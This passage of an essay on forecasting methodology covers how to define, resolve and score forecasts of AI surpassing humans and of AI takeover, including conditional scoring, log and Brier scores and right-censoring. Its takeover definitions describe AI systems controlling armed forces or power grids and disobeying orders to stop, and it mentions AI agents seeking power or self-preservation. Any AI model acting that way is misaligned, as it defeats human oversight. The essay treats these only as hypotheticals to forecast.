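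From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their machine-written questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, where people write the questions. Three cases are too few to show that the machine-written questions were better, because their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. They also write that even professionally curated questions frequently end in annulment or disputes over the answer. In their own test, three AI judges using the same criteria failed to agree on 131 of 1,499 questions, or about 9%.

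Those questions ran for about three months and mostly concerned things like regulations, markets and court cases. A question about AI takeover that runs for decades would probably do worse.

The rules should distinguish between annulling a question because of a problem with its criteria or evidence and treating a forecast as void because its condition was not met. Otherwise, a judge facing an awkward result could call it either annulled or void.

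When no published figure can settle a question, a person or a panel has to decide. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions is about AI that plans and has strategic awareness, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith defines it. It resolves to "yes" if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident such an AI exists. If he is unavailable, people who were researchers at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2022 nominate a panel to decide instead. The clairvoyant could easily answer this question, but forecasters have to predict Carlsmith's opinion as well as the progress of AI. Many of the other questions refer only to "a panel of experts", so she would have to ask which experts.

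Even a short-term question can need a replacement judge. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, and traders discussed whether the market should copy another market's result. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct level of AI risk for us to assess in 2023?* plans to settle it with a poll in 2100. A trader asked what should happen if the creator had died by then, and the answer was that whoever was in charge should run the same poll as faithfully as possible.

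### What strict criteria miss

Tighter wording makes a forecast easier to judge but can move the question away from what the forecaster feared. The commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The under-5,000 criterion is easy to judge, but on that view it misses most of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its own definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Some of the experts' fears never became questions. McCaslin and colleagues marked several prompts "Not completed", including one about ordinary AI agents commonly taking mild steps to gain power or preserve themselves.

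The threshold event has the same problem in the other direction, because a system might pass every listed test and still fall short of what people mean by general intelligence. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small Manifold market, traders put a 76% chance on the market's creator being unwilling to call the system that meets Metaculus' criteria AGI. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that developers also tune their models to published tests, and proposes letting a judge design work tasks that the AI has not seen. That makes the test harder to game, but forecasters then have to predict how demanding the judge will be.

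Forecasters can put a number on the mismatch. Suppose someone gives the takeover she fears a 50% chance, thinks a strict set of criteria would catch 60% of such takeovers, and thinks it would give a false "yes" in 2% of the worlds without one. Her probability for the strict question should be

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 31%

A judge who scored her on 50% would be scoring a forecast she never made. If the strict question resolved to "no", she should still think there was a 29% chance that the takeover had happened (0.20 divided by 0.69), unless she had other evidence. A "no" would hardly reassure her when the criteria miss so many takeovers, so it is worth giving up some precision to let a panel decide part of the question.

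### A rewrite of Hinton's two terms

A forecaster who shared Hinton's worry might define the events like this:

| | Threshold event | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | AI systems run by one organisation do at least as well as leading specialists on 95 or more of 100 cognitive tasks, at no greater cost | For 12 months in a row, AI systems run the armed forces or electricity supply of countries with over half the world's people, and disobey orders to stop from everyone with legal authority over them |
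| What also counts | Secret systems, if the panel can test them | A fall in population below 5,000, if it would not have happened had AI systems obeyed their operators |
| What does not count | Physical work, or tasks published in advance | Systems that still obey some person or group, however illegitimate |
| Evidence | A yearly test with new, sealed tasks | Public evidence available up to two years after the deadline |
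| Who decides | Seven people, named in advance, with five votes needed for "yes" | The same panel |
| If a member leaves | The remaining members appoint a replacement within six months | The same |
| When to annul | No valid test takes place before the deadline | The panel finds that the public evidence cannot settle the matter |

The 95% figure comes from the definition of powerful AI, but here it applies to a list of tasks that the panel draws up, so nobody has to count "economically relevant domains". A system that beat specialists at every desk job but couldn't repair a pipe would meet the threshold. That seems consistent with what Hinton meant, since he spoke of intelligence and reasoning.

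The general's coup would not be a takeover while his systems obeyed him. If they ignored his order to stand down, the 12 months would start that day, provided they controlled enough of the world. A hidden takeover would resolve to "no" unless evidence emerged in time. A gradual one would count only if somebody with authority tried to reverse it and failed. A forecaster who most fears a gradual takeover that nobody tries to reverse should let the panel also count cases where it finds, by the same five votes, that an order to stop would have failed.

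The takeover column still needs a deadline tied to the date of the threshold event, like the five years in will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). It also needs a new probability, because Hinton gave his two 50% figures for his own wording and might well give different ones for these definitions.

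## Scoring a forecast that depends on a condition

Once the definitions are settled, the panel can rule on the threshold event after each yearly test. The takeover forecast needs another rule, because Hinton's 50% chance applies only if AI surpasses human intelligence first. The standard practice is to score a conditional forecast if its condition comes true and void it otherwise.

Metaculus explains conditional scoring with a weather example. A forecaster gives two probabilities for rain tomorrow, one if it rains today and one if it doesn't. If it rains today, the second forecast is void (Metaculus says "annulled"). If tomorrow is then dry, the first resolves to "no" and gets an ordinary score.

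Voiding may seem to let forecasters off lightly, but the obvious alternatives reward the wrong numbers. Suppose a judge recorded "no takeover" whenever AI failed to pass the threshold. Someone with Hinton's beliefs would then expect the best score from reporting 25%, the chance of both events. In logic textbooks, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, and a judge who followed them would make 75% the best report. Under voiding, the best report is the honest 50%. If the condition has a chance *c* of coming true, the expected Brier score is

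*c* × [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²]

where *p* is again the forecaster's belief and *q* her report. The factor *c* multiplies everything, so the minimum stays at *q* = *p*. It does make carelessness cheap when the condition is unlikely. If *c* is 5%, reporting 90% instead of an honest 50% costs only 0.008 on average.

If Hinton's condition is that AI surpasses human intelligence by December 2043, then on the deadline reading his own estimate implies a 50% chance that his takeover forecast will never be scored. Without a date in the condition, a judge couldn't declare the forecast void, because AI might still surpass human intelligence in 2044.

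### A deadline for the takeover

Without a deadline, events can resolve Hinton's takeover forecast to "yes" but never to "no". A deadline of ten years after the threshold date fixes this. A fixed calendar date would also work, but it would give an early AI much longer to take over than a late one. With the ten-year limit, the forecast closes as follows:

| What happens | Result for the takeover forecast | When it closes |
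|---|---|---|
| No threshold event by December 2043 | Void | December 2043 |
| Threshold event in December 2030, no takeover | No | December 2040 |
| Threshold event in December 2043, no takeover | No | December 2053 |
| Takeover within ten years of the threshold event | Yes | When the panel confirms it |

The panel accepts evidence for two years after a deadline, so its last possible ruling comes in December 2055. It will probably finish much sooner. On the straight-line curve, there is a 50% chance that the forecast is void in December 2043 and a 17% chance that AI passes the threshold by December 2033, in which case the ten years also end by December 2043. The chance of reaching the final deadline by the end of 2043 is therefore at least two-thirds.

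Hinton's 50% covered takeovers at any later time, so the forecast needs a new probability now that it has a deadline. If he thought four in five of those takeovers would happen within ten years, the new probability should be 40%. The examples below still use 50% to keep the arithmetic simple.

An AI that was poor at law and chemistry might still take over, and the forecast would then be void because no system had passed the threshold. A forecaster who thinks such a takeover is likely enough to matter should give it a separate probability.

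### Adding the two scores together

Call the threshold event A and the takeover B. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, known as the chain rule:

log P(A and B) = log P(A) + log P(B given A)

The same holds for A without B. Hinton's two 50% figures therefore give these log scores:

| Outcome | His probability | Threshold part | Takeover part | Total |
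|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold event | 50% | −0.69 | void | −0.69 |
| Threshold event, no takeover | 25% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| Both | 25% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

Each total is the logarithm of the probability he gave to that whole outcome. The totals are the same whether he forecasts in two steps or gives probabilities for all three outcomes at once. The first total is better than the others only because the first outcome involves one scored forecast instead of two, so totals are useful for comparing forecasters who faced the same outcome.

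Brier scores don't add up in this way. Scoring Hinton's forecast in two steps gives 0.25 if there is no threshold event and 0.50 if there is one. Scoring all three outcomes at once gives 0.19 and 0.44 respectively, where the score is half the sum of the squared differences, to be consistent with the yes-or-no version.

The gap is the same for all three outcomes here, but it depends on the forecast, so it can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose a colleague of Hinton's also gives the threshold event 50% but is certain that a takeover would follow. If AI never passes the threshold, the two-step method gives both of them 0.25, while the all-at-once method gives Hinton 0.19 and his colleague 0.25. Her score is worse because of her opinion about takeover, even though the condition for testing it never arose. The log score gives both −0.69.

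MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, finds the same fault in a football example. Brazil beats Ghana, and the Brier score ranks a forecaster who gave Brazil 50% above one who gave it 55%, because of how they divided the remaining probability between a draw and a loss. Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, prove that the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that both ignores the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen and gives the same total whether a forecast is made in stages or all at once.

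*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that, in betting markets, only logarithmic rules let a trader bet on B given A without changing the market's probability of A. A trader who knows a lot about takeover but nothing about timelines can then correct the market's conditional forecast of takeover without changing its forecast of timelines.

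A judge could avoid conditions altogether by scoring the product, a 25% chance that both events happen. That forecast is never void. But people can reach 25% by very different routes. Compare Hinton with a rival who gives the threshold event 80% and a takeover after it about 31%:

| Outcome | Hinton's two parts | Rival's two parts | The 25% product, for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold event | −0.69 | −1.61 | −0.29 |
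| Threshold event, no takeover | −1.39 | −0.60 | −0.29 |
| Both | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

If AI surpasses us and we stay in charge, the evidence favours the rival forecast by 2.2 to one. Multiplying the probability that AI surpasses us by the probability that it then takes over, and scoring only the product, misses this because it treats a world without such AI and a world where people control it as the same result. It is better to score the two probabilities separately, using the log score.

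### When people can make the condition fail

Christiano's forecast of roughly even odds is conditional on how people choose to build AI. According to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), it applies if developers "build this as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". EconoTimes words the condition as labs failing to take proactive steps. Both wordings are too vague for a judge to decide whether the condition was met. For example, it is unclear whether a lab that doubles its safety staff in March 2027 has taken a proactive step.

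Suppose a forecast of AI takeover is conditional on labs taking no steps to prevent it. On a strict reading, any step counts, so the forecast is void almost at once. A looser reading, which counts only adequate steps, is worse because the outcome then influences the ruling. After a takeover, everyone will agree that the steps were inadequate, so the condition held and the forecast was right. After three years without a takeover, the forecaster can argue that the labs must have done enough, which makes the forecast void rather than wrong.

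The condition needs criteria as strict as those for the takeover. For example, it could require that no government limits the size of training runs and that no leading lab pauses its largest run for more than 90 days. A panel should decide whether the condition was met without considering whether a takeover followed.

Even a clear condition can bias the score if it can fail partway through the window. Suppose 100 worlds start at full speed and would see 50 takeovers in three years if nobody slowed down, 25 of them in the first 18 months. After 18 months, governments in 45 of the 75 surviving worlds slow development, which voids those 45 forecasts. Ten of the other 30 worlds then have a takeover. The judge scores 55 forecasts, and 35 of them, or 64%, resolve to "yes". The correct forecast of 50% looks too low, because voiding removed only worlds that had survived the first 18 months. It would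 be cleaner to ask about takeover in the two years after a year at full speed, so that the condition is settled before the forecast window opens.

Christiano would be glad to see his condition fail, though Wells reports that Christiano thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed AI development. If a warning like his prevents the condition from being met, the forecast is void. The forecaster then gets no credit for a forecast that may have been very useful, and the void result doesn't show whether the danger was real.

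Unconditional forecasts can defeat themselves more directly. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 50% chance at full speed and 20% if governments brake. She thinks full speed is 80% likely, so her overall forecast is 44%. But governments listen to her, and the chance of full speed falls to 100% minus the number she announces. If she announces 44%, the true figure becomes 37%. Only a forecast of about 38% stays correct after governments react to it. Her conditional figures of 50% and 20% don't change, which is a good reason to publish them alongside the overall number. The overall number will still get a score if the condition fails.

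*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that when forecasts settle a decision by a fixed rule, no scoring rule can always make truthful reporting the best policy. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two safety plans forecasters think less likely to fail. One forecaster believes plan A has a 90% chance of failing and plan B 50%. If she says so, the government picks B, and she expects a Brier score of 0.25. If she falsely puts B at 95%, the government picks A, the plan she thinks more likely to fail, but her expected score improves to 0.09 because she is scored on her honest 90% forecast for A.

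### What an action causes and what it reveals

The question "If governments slow AI development, what is the chance of a takeover?" can be causal, about what slowing would bring about, or evidential, about how often takeovers happen in worlds where governments slow down. The evidential answer also reflects whatever the governments' decision reveals about those worlds.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with face masks. Suppose forecasters estimate US deaths from COVID-19 twice, once on the condition that the government mandates masks for at least three months and once on the condition that it doesn't. A forecaster may believe that a mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths with one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when the pandemic is bad. Policymakers could then mistakenly conclude that mandates cause deaths,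 as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out.

The same thing can happen with AI, since an alarming incident would make governments likelier to act. In this invented example, the forecaster doesn't know whether AI will be hard or easy to control:

| | Control is hard | Control is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is our world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that governments brake | 80% | 10% |
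| Takeover at full speed | 60% | 10% |
| Takeover if governments brake | 40% | 5% |

Braking lowers the risk of takeover whether control is hard or easy. On the causal reading, the chance of takeover is 35% at full speed and 22.5% with braking. On the evidential reading, it is 19% if governments don't brake and 36% if they do, because braking usually means that control has turned out to be hard.

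A judge sees only the outcome of the choice people actually make, so an ordinary conditional score rewards evidential probabilities. Christiano's phrase about building AI as quickly as we can sounds causal. If he meant it causally, a judge who scores his 50% only if development stays at full speed may be scoring the wrong number. If labs are still at full speed in 2029, probably nothing very frightening has happened, and his evidential probability for that case could be well below 50%.

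### Ways to get at the causal number

Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged in the short run. Forecasters then don't have to wonder what crisis led to the policy. Comparing this forecast with an unconditional one can still understate the policy's effect, because the unconditional forecast includes the chance that the government adopts the policy later. In the example above, the unconditional chance of takeover is about 27%, so immediate braking seems to lower it by only four percentage points, while the difference between braking and full speed is 12.5 points. To deal with this, Karger and colleagues suggest a third question, about the outcome if the government does not act immediately.

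A larger problem is that governments will almost certainly not halt AI development tomorrow morning, and if they don't, the forecast is void. Partly for this reason, Karger and colleagues use reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters on how well they predict another skilled group's forecasts.

If the decision is randomised, the forecast can still be checked against real outcomes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, compares conditional forecasts to studies of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself may help only a little. If a coin flip decides whether governments brake, their braking is not evidence of how hard AI is to control, and the two readings of the forecast agree.

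Randomising can also restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest in the case of the two safety plans. The government gives each plan some chance of adoption, and the judge divides her score by the chance that the adopted plan was given. Her expected reward for each forecast then no longer depends on which plan she makes likelier. The drawback, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes, is that the decision-maker must sometimes choose an action that is worse according to the forecasts.

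In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by conditional markets, suggests that a government randomly reject perhaps 5% of the changes it was about to adopt. This is less harmful than adopting changes at random. It gives good estimates of what happens without a change but leaves the estimates for adopted changes open to bias. No government should decide at random whether to let AI development run at full speed, and if one did, we would learn the result of only one draw. Randomising makes more sense for small, repeated choices, such as which of a lab's models get an extra month of testing.

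Hanson also recommends announcing the time of the decision and paying for information just before it. If forecasters already know everything the deciders know, they learn nothing new from the decision. In the example, forecasters who knew that control was hard would say 60% for full speed and 40% for braking on either reading. With AI, though, the deciders often have information that outsiders lack, such as unreleased models and classified intelligence.

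### How climate scientists checked conditional forecasts

Climate projections are conditional on what people emit, and the emissions in a scenario never exactly match the real ones. A rule that voids a forecast unless its condition is met exactly would therefore void every projection. Climate scientists can still check an old projection by calculating how much warming its model gives for the emissions that actually occurred and comparing that with the observed warming.

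The climate scientist James Hansen's best-known projection, from 1988, turned out too warm. Part of the error came from his scenario, which assumed too much growth in chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that countries later phased out under the Montreal Protocol. Rerunning the model with the real emissions removes that part of the error and tests the model's physics more fairly.

This works because a climate model gives a warming figure for any level of emissions, while Christiano gave a number for only one pace of development. A forecaster could do the same as the climate model by stating, for example, a 50% chance of takeover if the largest training runs keep growing at the 2026 rate, 35% if they grow half as fast and 20% if they stop growing. A judge could then look up the probability for whatever pace occurred.

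This check would still be much weaker than the climate one. Climate scientists get a new temperature measurement every year. Warming also has little immediate effect on emissions, so the causal and evidential readings of the forecast are nearly the same. Three years of AI development would give only one "yes" or "no", and any early signs of danger would probably change the pace of development.

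## Scoring while the event has not happened

Suppose it is December 2033, ten years after Hinton's interview, and AI has still not surpassed human intelligence. The window has another ten years to run, but people will want to know how his forecast is doing. The date of the threshold event is right-censored, which means the judge knows only that it lies after the last date observed. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends and some patients are still alive. These patients have no date of death to record, but leaving them out would bias the results because they are the ones who lived longest.

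A judge can score the forecast even if the event has not happened, as long as it is a time-to-event forecast, which gives a probability distribution over when the event will happen and allows for it never happening.

### Cutting off the forecast where the evidence stops

*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) and *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) recommend the same procedure. The judge chooses a cut-off date and, in both the forecast and the observation, merges all later dates and "never" into one outcome, "not by the cut-off". She then applies an ordinary proper scoring rule. If a forecaster gives 50% to dates up to December 2043, 40% to later dates and 10% to "never", a judge with a December 2043 cut-off merges the last two into 50% for "not by the cut-off".

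The merged forecast gives a probability to every outcome the judge could observe by the cut-off, so under a proper scoring rule forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they believe. "Never" needs no special treatment, because the judge doesn't have to distinguish it from a late arrival. But this also means the score doesn't depend on how a forecaster divides the remaining probability between the two. Suppose two forecasters agree on every date up to 2043, but one is certain that AI will surpass us by 2050 and the other thinks it will happen by 2043 or never. They get the same score in 2043 whatever happens. Jonkers and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a study that follows patients for two years can't test a forecast of their five-year risk.

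The cut-off must also be unrelated to the date of the event. In Jonkers and colleagues' hospital example, observation ends when patients leave intensive care or die. Severe illness could both end observation sooner and cause the kidney injury being forecast, so the patients still under observation might not be typical. A calendar date fixed in advance avoids this problem, unless the event itself can stop the scoring, as a takeover might.

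### The log score with a cut-off

Applied to the log score, the procedure gives this penalty for a cut-off at year *c*:

- −log *f*(*t*) if the event happens at year *t*, before the cut-off
- −log[1 − F(*c*)] if it has not happened by the cut-off

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability per year around *t*. If a panel tests AI once a year, *f*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to that year. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this score is proper. Metaculus applies the second line to its date questions when the event falls after the last date in the question's range.

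Suppose forecaster A uses the straight-line curve, which spreads a 50% probability evenly over years 5 to 20. Forecaster B, a sceptic, spreads only 5% over the same years. Both assign the remaining probability to later dates and "never".

| What has happened | A's penalty | B's penalty | The evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event by year 5 (December 2028) | 0 | 0 | neither |
| No event by year 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 | B by 1.18 to one |
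| No event by year 15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | B by 1.45 to one |
| No event by year 20 (December 2043) | 0.69 | 0.05 | B by 1.9 to one |
| Event in any one year from 5 to 20 | 3.40 | 5.70 | A by 10 to one |

At year 20, for example, the ratio is B's 95% probability of a quiet window divided by A's 50%. De Punder, Diks and colleagues, who developed the general theory behind the cut-off procedure, prove in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2023) that the test based on this ratio is the most powerful available when the judge sees only the cut-off data.

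As of December 2026, both forecasters have perfect scores, because neither gave any probability to the first five years. The three years since the interview therefore provide no evidence about which of them is right.

Twenty years without AI surpassing us would also be surprisingly weak evidence for B. A reader who trusted A and B equally in 2023 should trust B only 66% if AI has not surpassed us by the end of 2043, but should trust A 91% if it does so within that window. It would take four independent forecasts like this, all with windows that pass without the event, to favour B as strongly as one forecast where the event happens favours A.

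Years without a takeover count heavily only against forecasters who gave takeover a high probability. If A had given 95% instead of 50%, a full window without a takeover would favour B by 19 to one.

The penalties in the table are useful only for comparing forecasters in the same row. A's penalty is much larger when AI arrives than when it doesn't, even though an arrival helps A's reputation, because the judge then scores a probability for one particular year. If she scored by month instead, both forecasters' penalties for an arrival would rise by about 2.5 and the gap between them would stay at 2.3.

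A and B spread their probability over the window in the same way, so the year of arrival doesn't affect their comparison. The year does matter when forecasters' curves have different shapes. One of the earlier examples puts all 50% between December 2028 and December 2031, and another expects slow progress that speeds up towards 2043. Ten years without a takeover favour the second forecaster by nearly two to one. If there is still no takeover by December 2043, that lead is gone, because the second forecaster also put 50% on the window. An interim score should therefore always include its date, and nobody should treat it as a preview of the final score.

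### A Brier score for every date

The Brier score also has a version with a cut-off. Imagine a separate yes-or-no question for every date up to the cut-off, each asking whether AI has surpassed us by then. The judge works out the Brier score for each question and adds them up over time:

score = ∫ [F(*s*) − *h*(*s*)]² d*s*, from *s* = 0 to the cut-off

where *h*(*s*) is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. Statisticians call this the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, or threshold-weighted CRPS. The "threshold" is the cut-off, since later dates get no weight. As with the ordinary Brier score, lower is better.

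If nothing happens by year 20, A's score is the sum of [(*s* − 5)/30]² over years 5 to 20, which is 15³/(3 × 30²), or 1.25. B's probabilities are a tenth of A's at every date, so B's score is a hundredth of that. An early arrival costs both of them much more:

| What happens by year 20 | A's threshold-weighted CRPS | B's threshold-weighted CRPS | The log score favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event in year 4 | 9.75 | 15.26 | neither, as both penalties are infinite |
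| Event in year 12 | 3.38 | 7.43 | A by 10 to one |
| Event in year 19 | 1.28 | 0.92 | A by 10 to one |
| No event | 1.25 | 0.01 | B by 1.9 to one |

The log score can't compare A and B on an arrival in year 4, because both gave it zero probability. The threshold-weighted CRPS can compare them. Both score badly, but A scores better because its probability climbs towards 50% in the years after the arrival, while B's stays near zero.

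If A moved five of the 50 percentage points to the first five years, the log penalty for an arrival in year 4 would be 4.6 instead of infinite, and the penalty for an arrival inside the window would rise only from 3.4 to 3.5. Metaculus does something similar for every forecaster by adding a small amount of probability across the whole range of a date question.

In the row for year 19, B gets the better score even though AI arrives inside the window, to which A gave ten times as much probability. This happens because AI had not yet surpassed us on most of the dates up to the cut-off, and B gave lower probabilities on all of them. Any arrival after about the middle of 2042 produces the same result. If the judge had set the cut-off one year later, A would have scored better.

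The score is still proper, but that only guarantees that honest forecasts score best on average, and a judge comparing two forecasters on one event has only one score for each. The log score is better for comparing A with B. Unlike the Brier score, it can also be added to the score for the takeover forecast to give a score for the two forecasts combined. The threshold-weighted CRPS is a useful second score when the event happens on a date that a forecaster had ruled out.

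A judge can learn a lot more from many forecasts, even if the event usually doesn't happen within the window, but nobody will have hundreds of separate windows for AI surpassing human intelligence. Taggart and colleagues used the threshold-weighted CRPS to compare two systems' seven-day forecasts of when rivers in the Nepean–Hawkesbury catchment, near Sydney, would next flood. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions, the river didn't reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. The average scores for minor floods were 3.3 hours for one system and 3.7 for the other, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the systems were equally good.

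### Methods that favour the wrong forecaster

Several simpler ways of handling an open window give bad results, even though they look reasonable. Taggart and colleagues tested two of them in a simulation, where they could work out in advance which forecaster should score best. Five invented forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. A product's life has three stages, which average three months, two months and one month.

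- Lucy knows only how long products last in general.
- Muli also knows how long the first part lasted for each product.
- Hannah knows the first two parts.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but expects the last part to be half as long as it really is on average.
- Omar also knows what Hannah knows, but expects the last part to be three times as long.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah each make the best possible use of what they know. A sound method should therefore put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. These are the average scores, where lower is better:

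| Method and cut-off | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only for products that failed within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | **0.237** | 1.127 |
| Survival-CRPS, 2 months | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.007 | **0.005** | 0.025 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | **0.232** | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | **0.479** | 0.558 | 0.943 |
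| Log penalty with cut-off, 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | **0.546** | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Log penalty with cut-off, 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | **0.969** | 1.260 | 1.397 |

The first two methods put Penny first, although she has the same information as Hannah and uses it worse. The other methods get the order right, but they don't settle every comparison. Omar beats Muli on the threshold-weighted CRPS with a six-month cut-off and loses with a twelve-month one. Omar has more information than Muli but makes more mistakes with it, and which of them is more useful depends on how far ahead the user needs to plan. The judge should choose the cut-off before anyone knows which forecaster it will favour.

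#### Scoring only the events that happened

About 21% of the products failed within four months. Most of these had a short last part, which is what Penny always predicts. The same thing would happen if someone reviewed AI forecasts by checking who came closest on the milestones that AI has already reached. Forecasters who always expect things early would look best, because the review would leave out all the milestones they wrongly expected by now.

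Suppose a judge applies this method to A and B and scores them only if AI surpasses us by 2043. Both would do best to claim that this is certain to happen within the window, since they would receive no penalty if it didn't. The judge could try to fix this by scoring only how well each predicted the date, given that it fell in the window. But A and B both spread their probability evenly over those 15 years, so they would tie. As de Punder and colleagues explain, this kind of scoring ignores the probability that the event falls outside the window, which is the only thing A and B disagree about.

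#### The survival-CRPS

*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed the survival-CRPS for medical forecasts and described it as proper. If nothing has happened by the cut-off, the score adds up the squared probabilities to that date, as the threshold-weighted CRPS does. If the event happens, the score also covers the forecast for all later dates, including those after the cut-off.

Rindt and colleagues show that this mismatch makes the score improper. Dates after the cut-off count only if the event has already happened, and for those dates a forecast of 100% scores best. With a fixed cut-off, forecasters therefore score best by saying the event is certain to happen by then, whatever they believe. In one of their examples, a false distribution gets a better score (1.646) than the true one (3.884).

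It is even less suitable for AI forecasts, because many of them include a chance of "never". If the event happens, a forecaster who gave "never" even a 1% chance falls short of 100% at every later date, and those shortfalls add up to an infinite penalty.

#### Filling in the missing date from the forecast

A judge may also be tempted to estimate the missing date from the forecast itself. If, under A, an AI that hasn't arrived by 2043 will probably arrive in the 2050s, she could score A as if the AI had arrived then. Some published methods refine this by using the forecast being tested to weight the cases where nobody saw the event.

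Jonkers and colleagues tested five such methods in four simulated settings, each time comparing the true distribution with four false ones. In one setting, the false distributions were designed to exploit the flaw, and three of the five methods ranked the true distribution last. Jonkers and colleagues' own scores, which never use the forecast to fill gaps in the evidence, ranked the true distribution first in all four settings.

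#### Averaging daily scores when a question closes early

Forecasting sites let people update their forecasts, so they usually score each day's forecast and average the scores. That causes trouble on questions that close as soon as the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open until the end of the year.

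Suppose a forecaster reports *q* for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the question's whole life and count in full. If it doesn't, they are only two weeks out of 52. Her expected score is

0.1 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *q*²

and she gets the best result by reporting 74%, although she believes 10%.

Sempere and Lawsen consider a two-year question about an event that could happen on only one day. For a forecaster who believes the event has a 1% chance, they give 99.86% as the best forecast to report. Their formula gives 88%, so they seem to have entered 1% as 1. Even 88% is far too high a forecast for a 1% chance.

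Long windows make the problem worse. If a forecaster on a 20-year question about AI surpassing humans sees a 3% chance of it happening in the first year and no chance after that, she would maximize her expected score by reporting 38% during the first year. A forecast about AI on a site with this rule could look alarming mainly because of the scoring.

Sempere and Lawsen found a real question that fits the pattern on the site Good Judgment Open, where the crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 was too high when the question opened. They don't think the forecasters were gaming the rule on purpose. People who happen to forecast in the way a rule rewards rise in the rankings, and others learn from their scores.

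Good Judgment Inc, the company behind the site, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against correcting it. The company's in-house platform for its best forecasters uses a proper scoring rule, but the public site may not. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, last updated in June 2024, still describes averaging scores over the days on which a forecaster had an active forecast, and questions about events "before" a date that generally close once the event has happened.

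The solution is to set each day's weight in advance. If a question closes a tenth of the way through its planned life, the average score up to then should get a tenth of the full weight. Metaculus does this by giving every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date a score of zero. This puzzles some users who correctly predict an event, such as a Moon landing, but get only a small score because it happens early.

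### Medians, ranges and expected years

Many forecasters give a date instead of a curve. A judge can score only some kinds of date before the event happens. Taggart and colleagues prove that she can score the median, or any other date defined by its probability, such as the date by which the event has a 10% chance of happening. She cuts off both the stated date and the actual one, as before. For a 10% date, the penalty is then 0.1 for each year the event comes after the stated date, or 0.9 for each year it comes before.

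A's median is December 2043 and B's is later still, if B has one at all. With a cut-off in December 2043, both become year 20, so A and B get the same score whatever happens. The 10% date separates them. For A it is year 8, and for B it falls after the cut-off and becomes year 20:

| What happens by year 20 | A's penalty for the 10% date | B's penalty for the 10% date |
|---|---|---|
| Event in year 4 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
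| Event in year 12 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| No event | 1.2 | 0 |

The simulation had the same problem. With a six-month cut-off, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell too late to check for about 97% of the products, so Taggart and colleagues needed 500,000 products instead of 10,000 to show that Muli's dates were better. Anyone who wants to learn something within a decade from an AI forecast should therefore ask for an early date, such as the 10% date, as well as the median.

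A judge can also score a range if each end has a stated probability. Hinton's "5 to 20 years" is such a range on the middle-half reading, so the judge could score it in December 2043 without knowing the rest of his curve. She couldn't do this on the window reading, because it doesn't give either end its own probability.

Asking forecasters for a mean date doesn't work if they must be scored before all the possible dates have passed. Suppose two forecasters both give an event a 90% chance of happening in year 10. One puts the other 10% on year 30, which makes the mean year 12. The other puts it on year 80, which makes the mean year 17. Their forecasts are identical up to a cut-off in year 20, so they expect the same evidence by then. No scoring rule that uses only this evidence can make 12 the single best answer for one of them and 17 for the other. Taggart and colleagues prove that the problem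 is general. It gets worse when the event might never happen, because a forecaster who gives "never" any probability has no finite mean date to report.

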